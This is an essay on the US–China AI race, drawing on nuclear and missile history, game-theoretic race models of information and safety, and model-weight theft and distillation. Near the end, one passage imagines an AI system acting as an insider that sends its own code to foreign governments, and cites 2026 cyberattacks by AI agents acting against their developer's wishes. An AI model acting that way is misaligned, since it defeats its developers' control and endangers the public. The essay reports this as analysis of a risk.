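In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, argues that Americans give too much weight to China's strengths in areas other than the best models. She writes that industry uses almost two thirds of China's electricity, and that extra power cannot replace the advanced chips China lacks. She doubts that China is winning back its scientists, since 87 of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still there in 2025. She also doubts that data gives China an advantage, because only about 1.1 per cent of web content is in Chinese and developers in both countries train on largely the same internet.

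80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. But revenue is a poor measure of deployment when a developer gives its models away. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes growing use of Chinese open-weight models around the world, including in the United States. El Financiero names Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase among the American companies that have adopted them.

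Officials can agree on these facts and still rank the countries differently. An American who expects a sudden breakthrough will look at chips and the best models and conclude that the United States leads. A Chinese official who expects wide use to matter most may put China first because of its factories, electricity and the spread of its models. A Taiwanese official could point out that the American lead depends on Taiwan's chip plants. A Russian or Ukrainian general may care more about which drones work under jamming than about test scores.

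If a decisive strategic advantage is possible, the American's ranking is probably the most useful, because a lead in electricity would not save a state whose rival was already dominant. The Chinese official's ranking makes more sense if AI becomes powerful gradually. Better spying would not settle the disagreement, because the two officials interpret the same evidence differently. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer.

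### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project began partly because of a mistaken belief about a rival. In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, split the uranium atom, and physicists abroad soon realised this might lead to a bomb. Germany had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists, and took over uranium mines in Czechoslovakia. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from those mines.

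The Allies' fear of a German bomb was reasonable, because Germany had a uranium programme and had started early. But the Allies knew little about its progress, and German secrecy was consistent with either a huge project or a small one. In 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and the programme continued as modest research on reactors.

That same year the United States began large-scale work on the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion and employed around 130,000 people at its peak. The Allies also attacked a plant in Norway that made heavy water for German reactor research. Norwegian commandos blew up equipment there in 1943, and American bombers struck the plant later that year.

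Alsos, an American intelligence team of soldiers and scientists, corrected the mistake in November 1944, when it reached Strasbourg and found the papers of the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. They showed that Germany was far from having a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project once he learned that there was no German bomb to deter. Almost all his colleagues stayed, and nine months after the discovery in Strasbourg the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan.

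In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) suggest that the United States put speed before safety in the Manhattan Project partly because it was uncertain about Germany's progress. Edward Teller, one of the project's physicists, feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but some worry remained until the first test. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

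The Americans spent years afraid that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, though the German program was far behind theirs. German scientists misjudged the race too. In August 1945, Heisenberg and other captured scientists heard about Hiroshima at Farm Hall, an English country house where the British were secretly recording their conversations. Heisenberg at first refused to believe the news, because the group had assumed that German research was ahead.

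### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first missile able to reach another continent, and in October it used a similar rocket to launch the satellite Sputnik. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

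The forecast described what Soviet factories could build if Soviet leaders chose to, but American analysts had little evidence of what the factories were actually building. U-2 spy planes had found no large missile bases, but they had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, usually gave the highest estimates, while the army and navy gave much lower ones.

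The United States responded by speeding up its missile programmes and placing shorter-range missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey. After taking office in 1961, Kennedy accelerated the silo-based Minuteman and the submarine-launched Polaris. By the late 1960s the country had 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 missile submarines.

Satellites corrected the error. In August 1960 the first successful mission of the Corona spy satellite photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. With more satellite pictures, American intelligence cut its estimate in September 1961 to between 10 and 25 launchers. This was still too high, since the Soviet Union had only about four long-range missiles ready to fire. Its first model was huge, expensive and slow to prepare for launch, so Soviet leaders had decided to build few and wait for a better one.

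The United States did not cancel the weapons it had ordered while it believed in the missile gap. It deployed most of its Minuteman missiles after lowering its estimate of the Soviet force. Like the Manhattan Project, the programme had gained other purposes and supporters by the time its original reason disappeared.

Governments overestimated their rivals in these two cases, but they sometimes underestimate them too. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought that the Soviet Union would most likely have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one the next month. The surprise over DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 also came from an underestimate. Officials who know this history cannot assume that an alarming report is exaggerated.

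### Whether AI is easier to observe

AI is far easier to observe than a missile in one respect, because rivals can test a model when its developer releases it for download. CAISI downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and published its assessment about three weeks after the model came out. The United States could not test Soviet missiles in 1958, and Khrushchev's boasts went unchecked for years. The Soviet Union kept even the name of its chief rocket designer secret, whereas AI companies advertise their products and need investors. Z.ai has sold shares in Hong Kong, and CAISI could report that its 2025 revenue was $105 million.

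Satellites can photograph data centres, but without agreed inspections the pictures show only what a state might be able to train. An analyst who uses China's electricity supply or chip purchases to predict when it will build superintelligence could repeat the mistake American analysts made in 1958, when they treated a guess about how many missiles Soviet factories could build as a forecast of how many they would build.

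AI capabilities are harder to observe than missiles, in ways that matter more in a crisis. A missile in a silo will have roughly the same range next month, but a developer can improve a model without changing anything a satellite would see. This is a particular problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

The most serious difference is that AI may leave less time to correct a mistaken estimate. The Allies took about five years to learn the truth about the German bomb, and the United States took four to learn the truth about Soviet missiles. If AI capability doubled every four months, it would double 12 times in four years, increasing about 4,000 times. An error lasting even one year would span three doublings, and the race might be over before anyone found evidence as revealing as Weizsäcker's papers.

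Jason Ross Arnold writes in AI Frontiers that he thinks China can spy on American AI development more easily than the United States can spy on China's, because American laboratories have poor security and an open society is easier to infiltrate. Chinese companies have close ties to a government with wide surveillance powers, so foreign agents would struggle to infiltrate them. The United States makes up for some of this disadvantage by testing the models that Chinese companies publish.

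China may stop releasing open-weight models. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that observers have predicted an end to the releases since early 2025, but they have continued. However, the Trivium China Podcast discussed a Financial Times report that China's commerce ministry was leading talks with large technology companies about tighter controls on sending model weights abroad. If the releases stopped, American analysts would lose their best evidence about Chinese AI and would have to guess the reason. Beijing might want to protect its companies' profits, keep dangerous models away from criminals, or hide a breakthrough.

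In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He guessed that the work had become secret because someone was building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet project. Flyorov was right, but an analyst who noticed a similar silence from Chinese AI companies would have no quick way to check whether the same explanation applied.

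## Would knowing a rival's position make the race safer?

In the 2013 race model, Armstrong and colleagues found that the risk of disaster usually rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. They call this an information hazard, meaning that people would be better off not knowing something true. The wartime race for the atomic bomb suggests that seeing a rival's progress could also make states race less dangerously. The Allies would have had much less reason to hurry if they had known in 1942 how little progress Germany was making.

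Knowing a rival's position can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on what a state learns. A state that discovers its rival is far behind can slow down, while one that discovers its rival is level has a new reason to cut back on safety.

### Three levels of knowledge

In the 2013 model, each team has a capability between 0 and µ and gives up some performance for safety, s. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for teams that know nobody's capability, teams that each know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. AI developers may have little idea of even their own capability, because they know how much money and talent they have but not how hard advanced AI is to build.

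Suppose two teams have the same safety level, s, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. A team that lowers its safety by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Each extra victory is worth s × e, where e is enmity, because the team's own success replaces its rival's. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and making those victories less safe lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(2e), so both teams choose that level of safety, or full safety if µ/(2e) is above 1.

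When each of two teams knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), again up to a maximum of 1. A weak team would rarely win by being careful, so it risks little by cutting safety, while a strong team would endanger a likely victory by doing so. When everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead.

The next table gives the risk of disaster for n teams, averaged over all the capabilities they might have. K stands for 1 + e(n − 1).

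| What each team knows | Risk when µ is small | Risk when µ is larger |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − µ/(en), if µ < en | 0 |
| Its own capability | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)K), if µ < K | Kⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)), if µ < e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

With two teams, the formulas give these results:

| Range of capability (µ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
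|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row, but a government can hardly choose not to know how good its own AI is. It has more control over what others know, so the practical comparison is between private knowledge, where each team knows only its own capability, and public knowledge, where every team knows every team's capability. Private knowledge is safer in three of these examples and public knowledge in one.

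### Weak teams and close rivals

Under private knowledge, only weak teams cut safety. With two teams, µ = 4 and e = 1, a team takes full precautions if its capability is at least 2. The more capable team wins, so the winner cuts safety only if both teams are below 2, which happens a quarter of the time. Under public knowledge, the leader cuts safety whenever the runner-up is within 1 of it, however strong both teams are, which happens about 44 per cent of the time. The leader also cuts safety by more. The average chance of disaster in these cases is 52 per cent, compared with 33 per cent when the winner cuts safety under private knowledge.

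For example, two teams with capabilities of 3.9 and 3.8 would both take full precautions if neither knew how close the other was. If they knew, the leader would cut its safety to 0.1. But teams with capabilities of 1.5 and 0.2 would be better off knowing. If each knew only its own capability, the leader would keep its safety at only 0.75, but it would take full precautions if it could see that its rival was 1.3 behind.

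Public knowledge helps when µ is small and the teams are not bitter enemies. If µ and e are both 0.5, even the strongest possible team sets its safety level at only 1/3 under private knowledge, because a rival could easily overtake it by cutting corners. If the team could see that its rival had a capability of only 0.1, it would raise its safety level to 0.8.

With two teams and µ of at least 1 + e, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when

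µ > ((1 + e)² + e²)/(3e).

At e = 0.5, this threshold is about 1.67. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who extended the model, give (1 + e)³ in their published article, but the 2013 formulas give a square. With the cube, the threshold at e = 1 would be 3, yet public knowledge is already more dangerous at µ = 2.

More competitors can strengthen the case for secrecy. With µ = 10 and e = 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk under private knowledge from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent, because it is unlikely that all five teams are weak. Under public knowledge, the same change raises the risk from 10 to 22 per cent, because the top two of five teams are more likely to be close in capability.

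Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information when both µ and enmity are low, and to keep it private when either is higher. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that teams need to reach an agreement.

The advice to keep secrets has another weakness. Teams in the model know the range of capabilities their rivals might have, so a strong team can infer that it is probably ahead. A government doesn't know this range. Suppose e is 1 and a state with a capability of 3 assumes the worst, that its rival also has 3. It will drop its precautions entirely, as it would in a real tie, even if its rival is far behind.

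### When luck plays a part

Emery-Xu and colleagues drop the assumption that the best performer always wins. In their model, two states have performance levels k₁ and k₂, each equal to capability minus safety, and the first state wins with probability

exp(mk₁)/(exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

Here m is decisiveness, or how reliably a small lead in performance wins the race. At m = 0, all competitors are equally likely to win. As m grows without limit, even the smallest lead guarantees a win, as in the 2013 model. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when researchers are still looking for an approach that works, and high when they are improving a technology they already understand.

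In this model, revealing capabilities makes states compete less if they learn they are far apart, but leads them to cut safety to win if they learn they are close. The temptation to cut safety in a tie depends on decisiveness. If two level states both have safety s, a state that cuts its own by ε raises its chance of winning by mε/4, and each extra victory is worth s × e. The loss is again ε/2, so the gain and loss balance at s = 2/(me). With e = 1, level states take full precautions if m is 2 or less, but keep their safety at only 0.4 if m is 5.

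The table compares a tie with a capability gap of 1, when e = 1 and both states know the gap.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a performance lead of 0.1 | Risk if the states are level | Risk if the gap is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% | 8% |
| 5 | 62% | 60% | 17% |
| 10 | 73% | 80% | 18% |
| No luck | 100% | 100% | 0% |

At m = 2, the gap is more dangerous than the tie. The laggard still has a 22 per cent chance of winning, and it cuts its safety to about 0.64 to get that chance. At the higher values of m, a tie is much more dangerous.

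Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when m is low and more dangerous when m is high. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous of the two at about m = 6. Below that, evenly matched states under public knowledge are unsure enough of the outcome to be more careful, while weak states with only private knowledge still gamble.

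A race with m = 6 is already quite decisive. If two states were level and one lowered its safety by 0.25 while the other kept its safety the same, the first state's chance of winning would rise from 50 to 82 per cent. Public knowledge can therefore be safer even when cutting corners gives a state a large advantage.

The threshold of m = 6 applies only to that example. If µ and e are both 0.5, public knowledge is safer even when luck has no effect. With µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, the 2013 formulas give the same risk, 49 per cent, for private and public knowledge. The extra danger from public knowledge above m = 6 therefore disappears again as m becomes very large.

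Nobody has measured m for AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* represents luck with σ, equivalent to 1/m, and its examples use σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, or m = 10 and m = 5. Those values of m fall on opposite sides of 6, so modellers who make similar assumptions about luck could give governments opposite advice about openness.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think a race becomes more decisive as the technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important work on fission. By 1942 the United States knew enough to forecast accurately how long its bombs would take to build. If they are right, openness about capabilities is safest early in a race and becomes more dangerous near the end, when governments will most want to know how close their rivals are.

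In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could make a race more dangerous, and cited experts who thought transformative AI was decades away. Progress since then has made those forecasts less reassuring. But fast progress does not by itself make a race decisive, because two states could both advance quickly along different paths without either being able to tell which will work.

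Emery-Xu and colleagues also model a race in which the loser can cause a disaster, with overall safety a weighted average of the winner's safety and the loser's. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer. With µ = 2, e = 1, no luck in the race and no state knowing its own or its rivals' capability, the risk of disaster is zero if only the winner's safety counts and 50 per cent if the loser's counts equally.

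In Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's analysis, a larger role for the loser also raises the risk under both private and public knowledge. Weak states may become more careful, because their precautions matter even if they lose, but stronger states become less careful, and this outweighs the gain. In a summary on the EA Forum, they conclude that if losers can cause disasters, policymakers should concentrate on the most capable competitors, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. They also warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

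### Evidence from past races

Emery-Xu and colleagues look for these effects in history. Before October 1957, President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority for the American satellite programme. The launch of Sputnik showed everyone that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. It failed to launch a satellite in December and succeeded in January 1958. South Africa, by contrast, kept its nuclear programme secret and had built six weapons by 1990 without starting a race.

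These cases fit the model only loosely. Sputnik shows that news of a close rival can make a state hurry, but a failed satellite launch did not threaten the world. South Africa was hiding its programme partly from two superpowers that were far ahead of it, so the case is weak evidence about close rivals that cannot see each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues also mention Argentina and Brazil, which could build nuclear weapons, as countries that can see they are far behind and choose not to race. But both have other reasons not to build a bomb.

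The missile gap casts doubt on the idea that a visible lead will calm a rival. Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet progress partly in the hope that the United States would think it was far behind and give up, but American leaders built missiles faster. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this response to a lack of reliable information and a fear of being weak. They think the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by credibly revealing its true capabilities. But those capabilities were modest, and revealing them would have denied Khrushchev the advantage he hoped to gain by exaggerating.

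Experiments also suggest that being behind can make competitors reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a player's general appetite for risk did not significantly predict later unsafe choices once the researchers controlled for the player's position and earlier moves in the game. *Humans Are More Diverse* describes a game of this kind in which a safe choice moves a player forward by 1 and an unsafe choice by 1.5. A player who is 0.5 behind a rival who chooses safely can catch up only by choosing unsafely.

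### Spying, testing and publishing

The race models assume that both sides have the same kind of knowledge, but spying may inform only one. Suppose luck plays no part, e is 1, and the leader and runner-up have capabilities of 1.2 and 1. If each knows only its own capability, the leader keeps its safety at 0.6. If the leader's spies secretly discover the runner-up's capability, the leader can raise its safety to almost 0.7 and still win. If the runner-up's spies discover the leader's capability instead, the runner-up can cut its safety to just under 0.4 and win. If both sides know everything, the leader's safety falls to 0.2.

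In this example, an American spy agency that discovered a close Chinese rival would do less harm by telling the president than by publishing its estimate. The advantage of secrecy depends on China not knowing what the agency found. Sharing the estimate with many allies would make a leak more likely, and China might react badly if it discovered how closely the United States was watching.

Published tests give both sides information, but not everything a state would want to know. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) treats tests for dangerous capabilities as estimates of the minimum that AI systems can do. If a model breaks into a computer network during a test, it has that ability, but a model that fails may have it too.

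A state can prove that it is strong more easily than that it is weak. This limits how much a large lead can reassure the leader, which can relax only if it is sure its rival is not close. American officials could accept CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 was six months behind and still worry about a secret Chinese model. China could let them test another weak model, but this would not prove that it had nothing better.

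The same result can affect the two countries differently. After a report that China was nine months behind, Washington might decide it had time for more testing, while Beijing might give up the race or take more risks. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a laggard is most likely to gamble if it is hostile and still fairly capable. A report that the two countries were level could lead both to cut back on safety, although the danger would be smaller if neither thought a slight lead would decide the race.

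An agency might try to avoid the problem by publishing only reassuring estimates, but people would then draw conclusions from its silence. If it reported large gaps every month and then stopped, officials in both countries would suspect that the gap had closed.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a related game in which an AI system can reveal whether a defender is strong or weak. Suppose half of all defenders are strong, and an attacker gains 6 from attacking a weak defender but loses 10 from attacking a strong one. If the attacker cannot tell them apart, it would lose 2 on average by attacking, so it stays away. Once strong defenders can prove their strength, they will, and the attacker can safely attack any defender that stays silent. Defenders can therefore be worse off on average than if nobody could prove anything. They could avoid this by agreeing in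 advance to reveal nothing, but a strong defender would be tempted to break the agreement.

### Safety practice and intent

A government could know how capable its rival's AI systems were without knowing how carefully the rival tested them, or whether it would slow down if others did. The two race models leave out this uncertainty. Each team infers its rival's level of safety from what it knows about the rival's capability and from a level of enmity known to both sides, so it never has to consider whether the rival is more cautious or less hostile than it seems.

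Seeing a rival's safety precautions would help if states could respond to them. If luck plays no part and two states know they are equally capable, neither takes any precautions. If inspectors could confirm that both were taking full precautions, and each state could respond at once to any cut, the two states could remove the risk and still have an equal chance of winning. If states couldn't respond, a careful one could be at a disadvantage, because an equally capable rival that saw its precautions could win by taking slightly fewer.

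Agreeing on safety checks before sharing capability estimates may also help, because a state that learns it is behind has more reason to break an agreement.

Newer models deal more fully with what states can learn from each other's behaviour. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms and finds that faster monitoring helps them keep to a safe pace only at intermediate levels of danger. They cannot sustain that pace when the danger is low enough, however quickly they see each other's progress, and a high enough danger lets them sustain it despite any delay.

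*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closer to including intent. In its model, two firms develop a technology, and each decides when to stop for good. The danger rises as the more advanced firm's technology improves, and ends only when both have stopped. Much as in the stag hunt, each firm would rather stop if its rival did too, but it suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. Trust is the probability each firm assigns to its rival being rational.

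With low trust, the firms always race until disaster strikes. With intermediate trust, they may both stop immediately or both race to disaster, depending on what each expects the other to do. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Fudenberg and Koh suggest the model may also apply to the United States and China. If so, evidence that a rival is willing to stop could matter more than a better estimate of its capability.

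In the model, transparency is how quickly a firm learns that its rival has stopped. At intermediate levels of trust, more transparency can make the race more dangerous before it makes it safer. If finding out takes a year, waiting for proof means another year of danger, so a firm may prefer to stop first. If it takes a month, waiting is less dangerous, and each firm may keep developing until it sees the other stop. If it takes a day, a firm that stops can expect its rival to follow almost immediately, so stopping first becomes attractive again. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore prevent an early halt.

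Rivals may also disagree about how dangerous the technology is. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* considers two AI laboratories that each receive private warnings and can share the evidence. Each has reason to suspect that the other is exaggerating a danger to slow its rival down, and a laboratory that shares only its most alarming evidence makes this suspicion worse. Both may also wait until the risk is very high before acting, because they fear losing their place in the race.

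In this model, a warning is most credible when the rival can almost check the evidence itself. A government that wants its warning believed might therefore have to help its rival run the same tests, which could also reveal how capable the government's own AI is.

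## How theft, defection and leaked model weights change the race

A spy with enough access to an AI project to judge its progress can often steal some of the work too. A project's lead can also shrink legally, when researchers change jobs or a company publishes its work. What a rival gains depends on whether it learns through spying, hiring or published work.

| Channel | What the rival gets | What it still lacks |
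|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | A finished model | The skill to build the next one |
| Stolen methods | Better ways to build many future models | The chips, data and engineers to use them |
| People who change sides | Methods, and a sense of what works | The equipment and colleagues they left behind |
| Distillation | Part of a model's ability | The weights, the methods and any unreleased model |
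| Open release | The weights, which everyone else gets too | Whatever the developer held back |

### A finished model or the means to build one

A thief who has a model's weights avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. RAND's study of how to protect model weights (2024) cites estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

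But the thief gets only one model. Suppose China is nine months behind and steals the best American model today. It catches up immediately. If its own research goes no faster than before, it will need nine months to build an equally good model itself, and by then it will be nine months behind again. The stolen model could speed up Chinese research, so the gap might not fully return, but China would probably have to keep stealing to stay level.

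Stolen methods stay useful for longer. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, nearly a threefold gain each year. A rival that stole a year's worth of methods could therefore do the same work with about a third of the chips. If American companies have 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese competitors, as the Institute for Progress reports, such a theft would cut their effective advantage to between five and six times, a serious loss that would still leave them well ahead.

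One example in the RAND report is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the preferred ones. A rival that had stolen this method before it was published could have improved every model it trained afterwards, though it would not have gained a model to run. A country with few chips or engineers could do much less with the method, but might sell it to someone better equipped.

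Methods are also harder to guard than weights. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, and a company can keep them on a few servers and watch for unusual copying. A method may fit into a few sentences, and it exists in code, documents and people's heads. Experts at a RAND workshop thought even the idea behind the transformer, the design that today's language models use, was simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

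### How well companies guard their models

RAND's 2024 study sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

Irregular, a security company, counts 38 distinct kinds of attack on model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights*, its summary of a study that its chief executive co-wrote. A defender has to block all of them, because an attacker needs only one that works.

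In July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote that AI companies were generally believed to be at security level 2 or 3 and could not reach level 4 or 5 within a few months. If so, a determined great power could probably have stolen their weights. The requirements for level 5 were still being developed in 2026, when *SL5 Standard for AI Security* offered a first version. Companies may have improved their security since 2025, but AI has also become much better at hacking. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

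RAND counted one clear case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In March 2023 somebody posted Meta's LLaMA online after Meta had shared it with researchers. In January 2024 an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral leaked one of its models. People with permission to use the models passed them on in both cases, so neither leak required state hackers. A government that had stolen weights would have good reason to hide it, so this short list is weak evidence of how often theft succeeds.

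### Insiders and defectors

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, shows how much one employee can take. Prosecutors said he moved more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over roughly a year, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The files described the hardware and software Google uses to train large models, so Ding took methods and designs, not weights. While still at Google, he founded a company in China, which proposed in one document to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Prosecutors said an intern used Ding's identity card to make him appear to be in the office.

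In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. In the ruling, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (Atkins, 2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced him to just under a year in prison for the thefts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department has since sanctioned his business network and that he is appealing.

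Ding's theft of files from Google is poor evidence of a Chinese state campaign, but it does suggest weak security at one of the world's richest technology companies. Ding was disorganised, yet he copied files for about a year, and a trained spy would presumably do better. However, the files did not give his company Google's chips or its thousands of engineers.

People can also carry knowledge abroad without stealing anything. The rocket scientist Qian Xuesen helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 American officials accused him of communist ties and revoked his security clearance. They kept him in the country for five years, then let him leave for China, where he led the missile programme. Governments that suspect Chinese-born AI researchers could make the same mistake and drive some of their best talent to a rival.

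An AI system might one day be the insider, and a company's background checks would not cover it. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who imagined a superintelligent system sending its code and engineering instructions to foreign governments and promising to help them dominate the world. The cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents in 2026 show that AI systems can act against their developer's wishes, although bargaining with a foreign state would be a much bigger step.

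### Distillation and open release

A developer can distil a rival's model using only an account that lets it query the model, so distillation is cheaper than theft and harder to prevent.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Earlier that month, OpenAI had complained to Congress about DeepSeek, and in April the White House made a similar accusation against Chinese companies.

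Chinese officials have called such accusations groundless and part of an American effort to hold back China's companies. In 2025, responding to an earlier accusation, DeepSeek's researchers said they had not deliberately trained their R1 model on OpenAI's answers, but that the web pages used for its basic training included some text written by OpenAI's models. Distillation is a standard way for companies to make smaller versions of their own models, so the dispute is over using a competitor's model without permission.

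Outsiders can't easily tell how much distillation helps Chinese companies, because Anthropic holds the account records and the companies hold the training data. If each exchange yielded 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would yield 16 billion, about 0.1 per cent of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model. That is far too little to replace basic training, but it could still be very useful in the last stages, when developers teach a model to write software or reason through a problem. The Institute for Progress estimate that distillation lets China close about half of the American lead is therefore possible, but the number of exchanges isn't enough to establish it.

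Distillation always lags a little behind, because a company can copy only models it can query. A government that told its developers to keep their best models secret would prevent others from distilling them, but customers would lose access too.

Publishing a model's weights gives rivals more than distillation does, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards. It is also less secret, because every government can see exactly what its rivals have gained. In 2024, researchers linked to China's army described a military chatbot that they had built on a version of Meta's Llama. The strongest open-weight models today are Chinese. They do little to help China catch up with the United States, but they stop most other countries from falling far behind China.

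### The spies at Los Alamos

The Soviet Union's theft of American bomb designs is the best historical test of how much time espionage can save. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team in 1944. In June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, including its dimensions. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American physicist, separately passed on information about its design, and David Greenglass, a machinist, supplied sketches of some parts. Soviet scientists could compare the reports and be surer that they were not a trick.

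The most valuable secret was implosion. A plutonium bomb needs explosives that squeeze the metal evenly from all sides, and Los Alamos turned to this method only after a simpler design failed. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy of the American one.

In 1951 a committee of Congress concluded that the spies had saved the Soviet Union at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb*, estimates one to two years. A Soviet test in 1951 supports his estimate. The bomb was the Soviet Union's own design, lighter than its first and about twice as powerful, so Soviet physicists could probably have succeeded by then without the stolen plans.

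A shortage of uranium limited how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb project. Igor Kurchatov, who led the project, reportedly thought that the uranium seized in Germany in 1945 had saved about a year, which is not much less than the stolen design saved. Chips may limit the value of theft in AI in the same way, because a rival with American methods would still need the computing power to use them.

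Stealing model weights has no good equivalent in the history of atomic espionage, because the weights are the working system and nobody could have smuggled a working bomb out of Los Alamos. The time saved by theft could also matter more in AI. The United States kept its independence even though spying let the Soviet Union test a bomb in 1949 instead of 1951, but a gain of a year or two could decide who wins a race that ends within months of a breakthrough.

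The Americans did not know how much they had lost. Decoded Soviet telegrams led investigators to Fuchs in 1949, and he confessed in January 1950, more than four years after handing over the design. The Soviet test came earlier than the Americans expected and helped persuade President Truman to press ahead with the hydrogen bomb, which put the United States in a second race.

### What a theft does to the leader's safety

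In the 2013 race model, the leader sets its safety level to its lead divided by enmity (Δ/e). If enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 40 per cent. If a theft closes three quarters of the lead, leaving 0.15, the leader cuts its safety to 0.15 and the risk rises to 85 per cent.

The damage from a theft depends on the size of the original lead. With enmity still at 1, a leader ahead by 4 could lose three quarters of its lead and still take full precautions. For a leader ahead by only 0.1, the same loss would raise the risk from 90 to 97.5 per cent. The risk would rise most for a leader ahead by 1, from zero to 75 per cent, because that lead was just enough for full safety.

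These figures assume that both sides know about the theft. The next table uses the example with a lead of 0.6 and shows what happens if the leader is wrong about the theft. In every row, the rival knows the truth and can respond to the leader's choice.

| What happened | What the leader believes | Who wins, and with what safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | No theft | The leader, 0.6 | 40% |
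| Theft | Theft | The leader, 0.15 | 85% |
| Theft | No theft | The thief, just under 0.45 | 55% |
| No theft | Theft | The leader, 0.15 | 85% |

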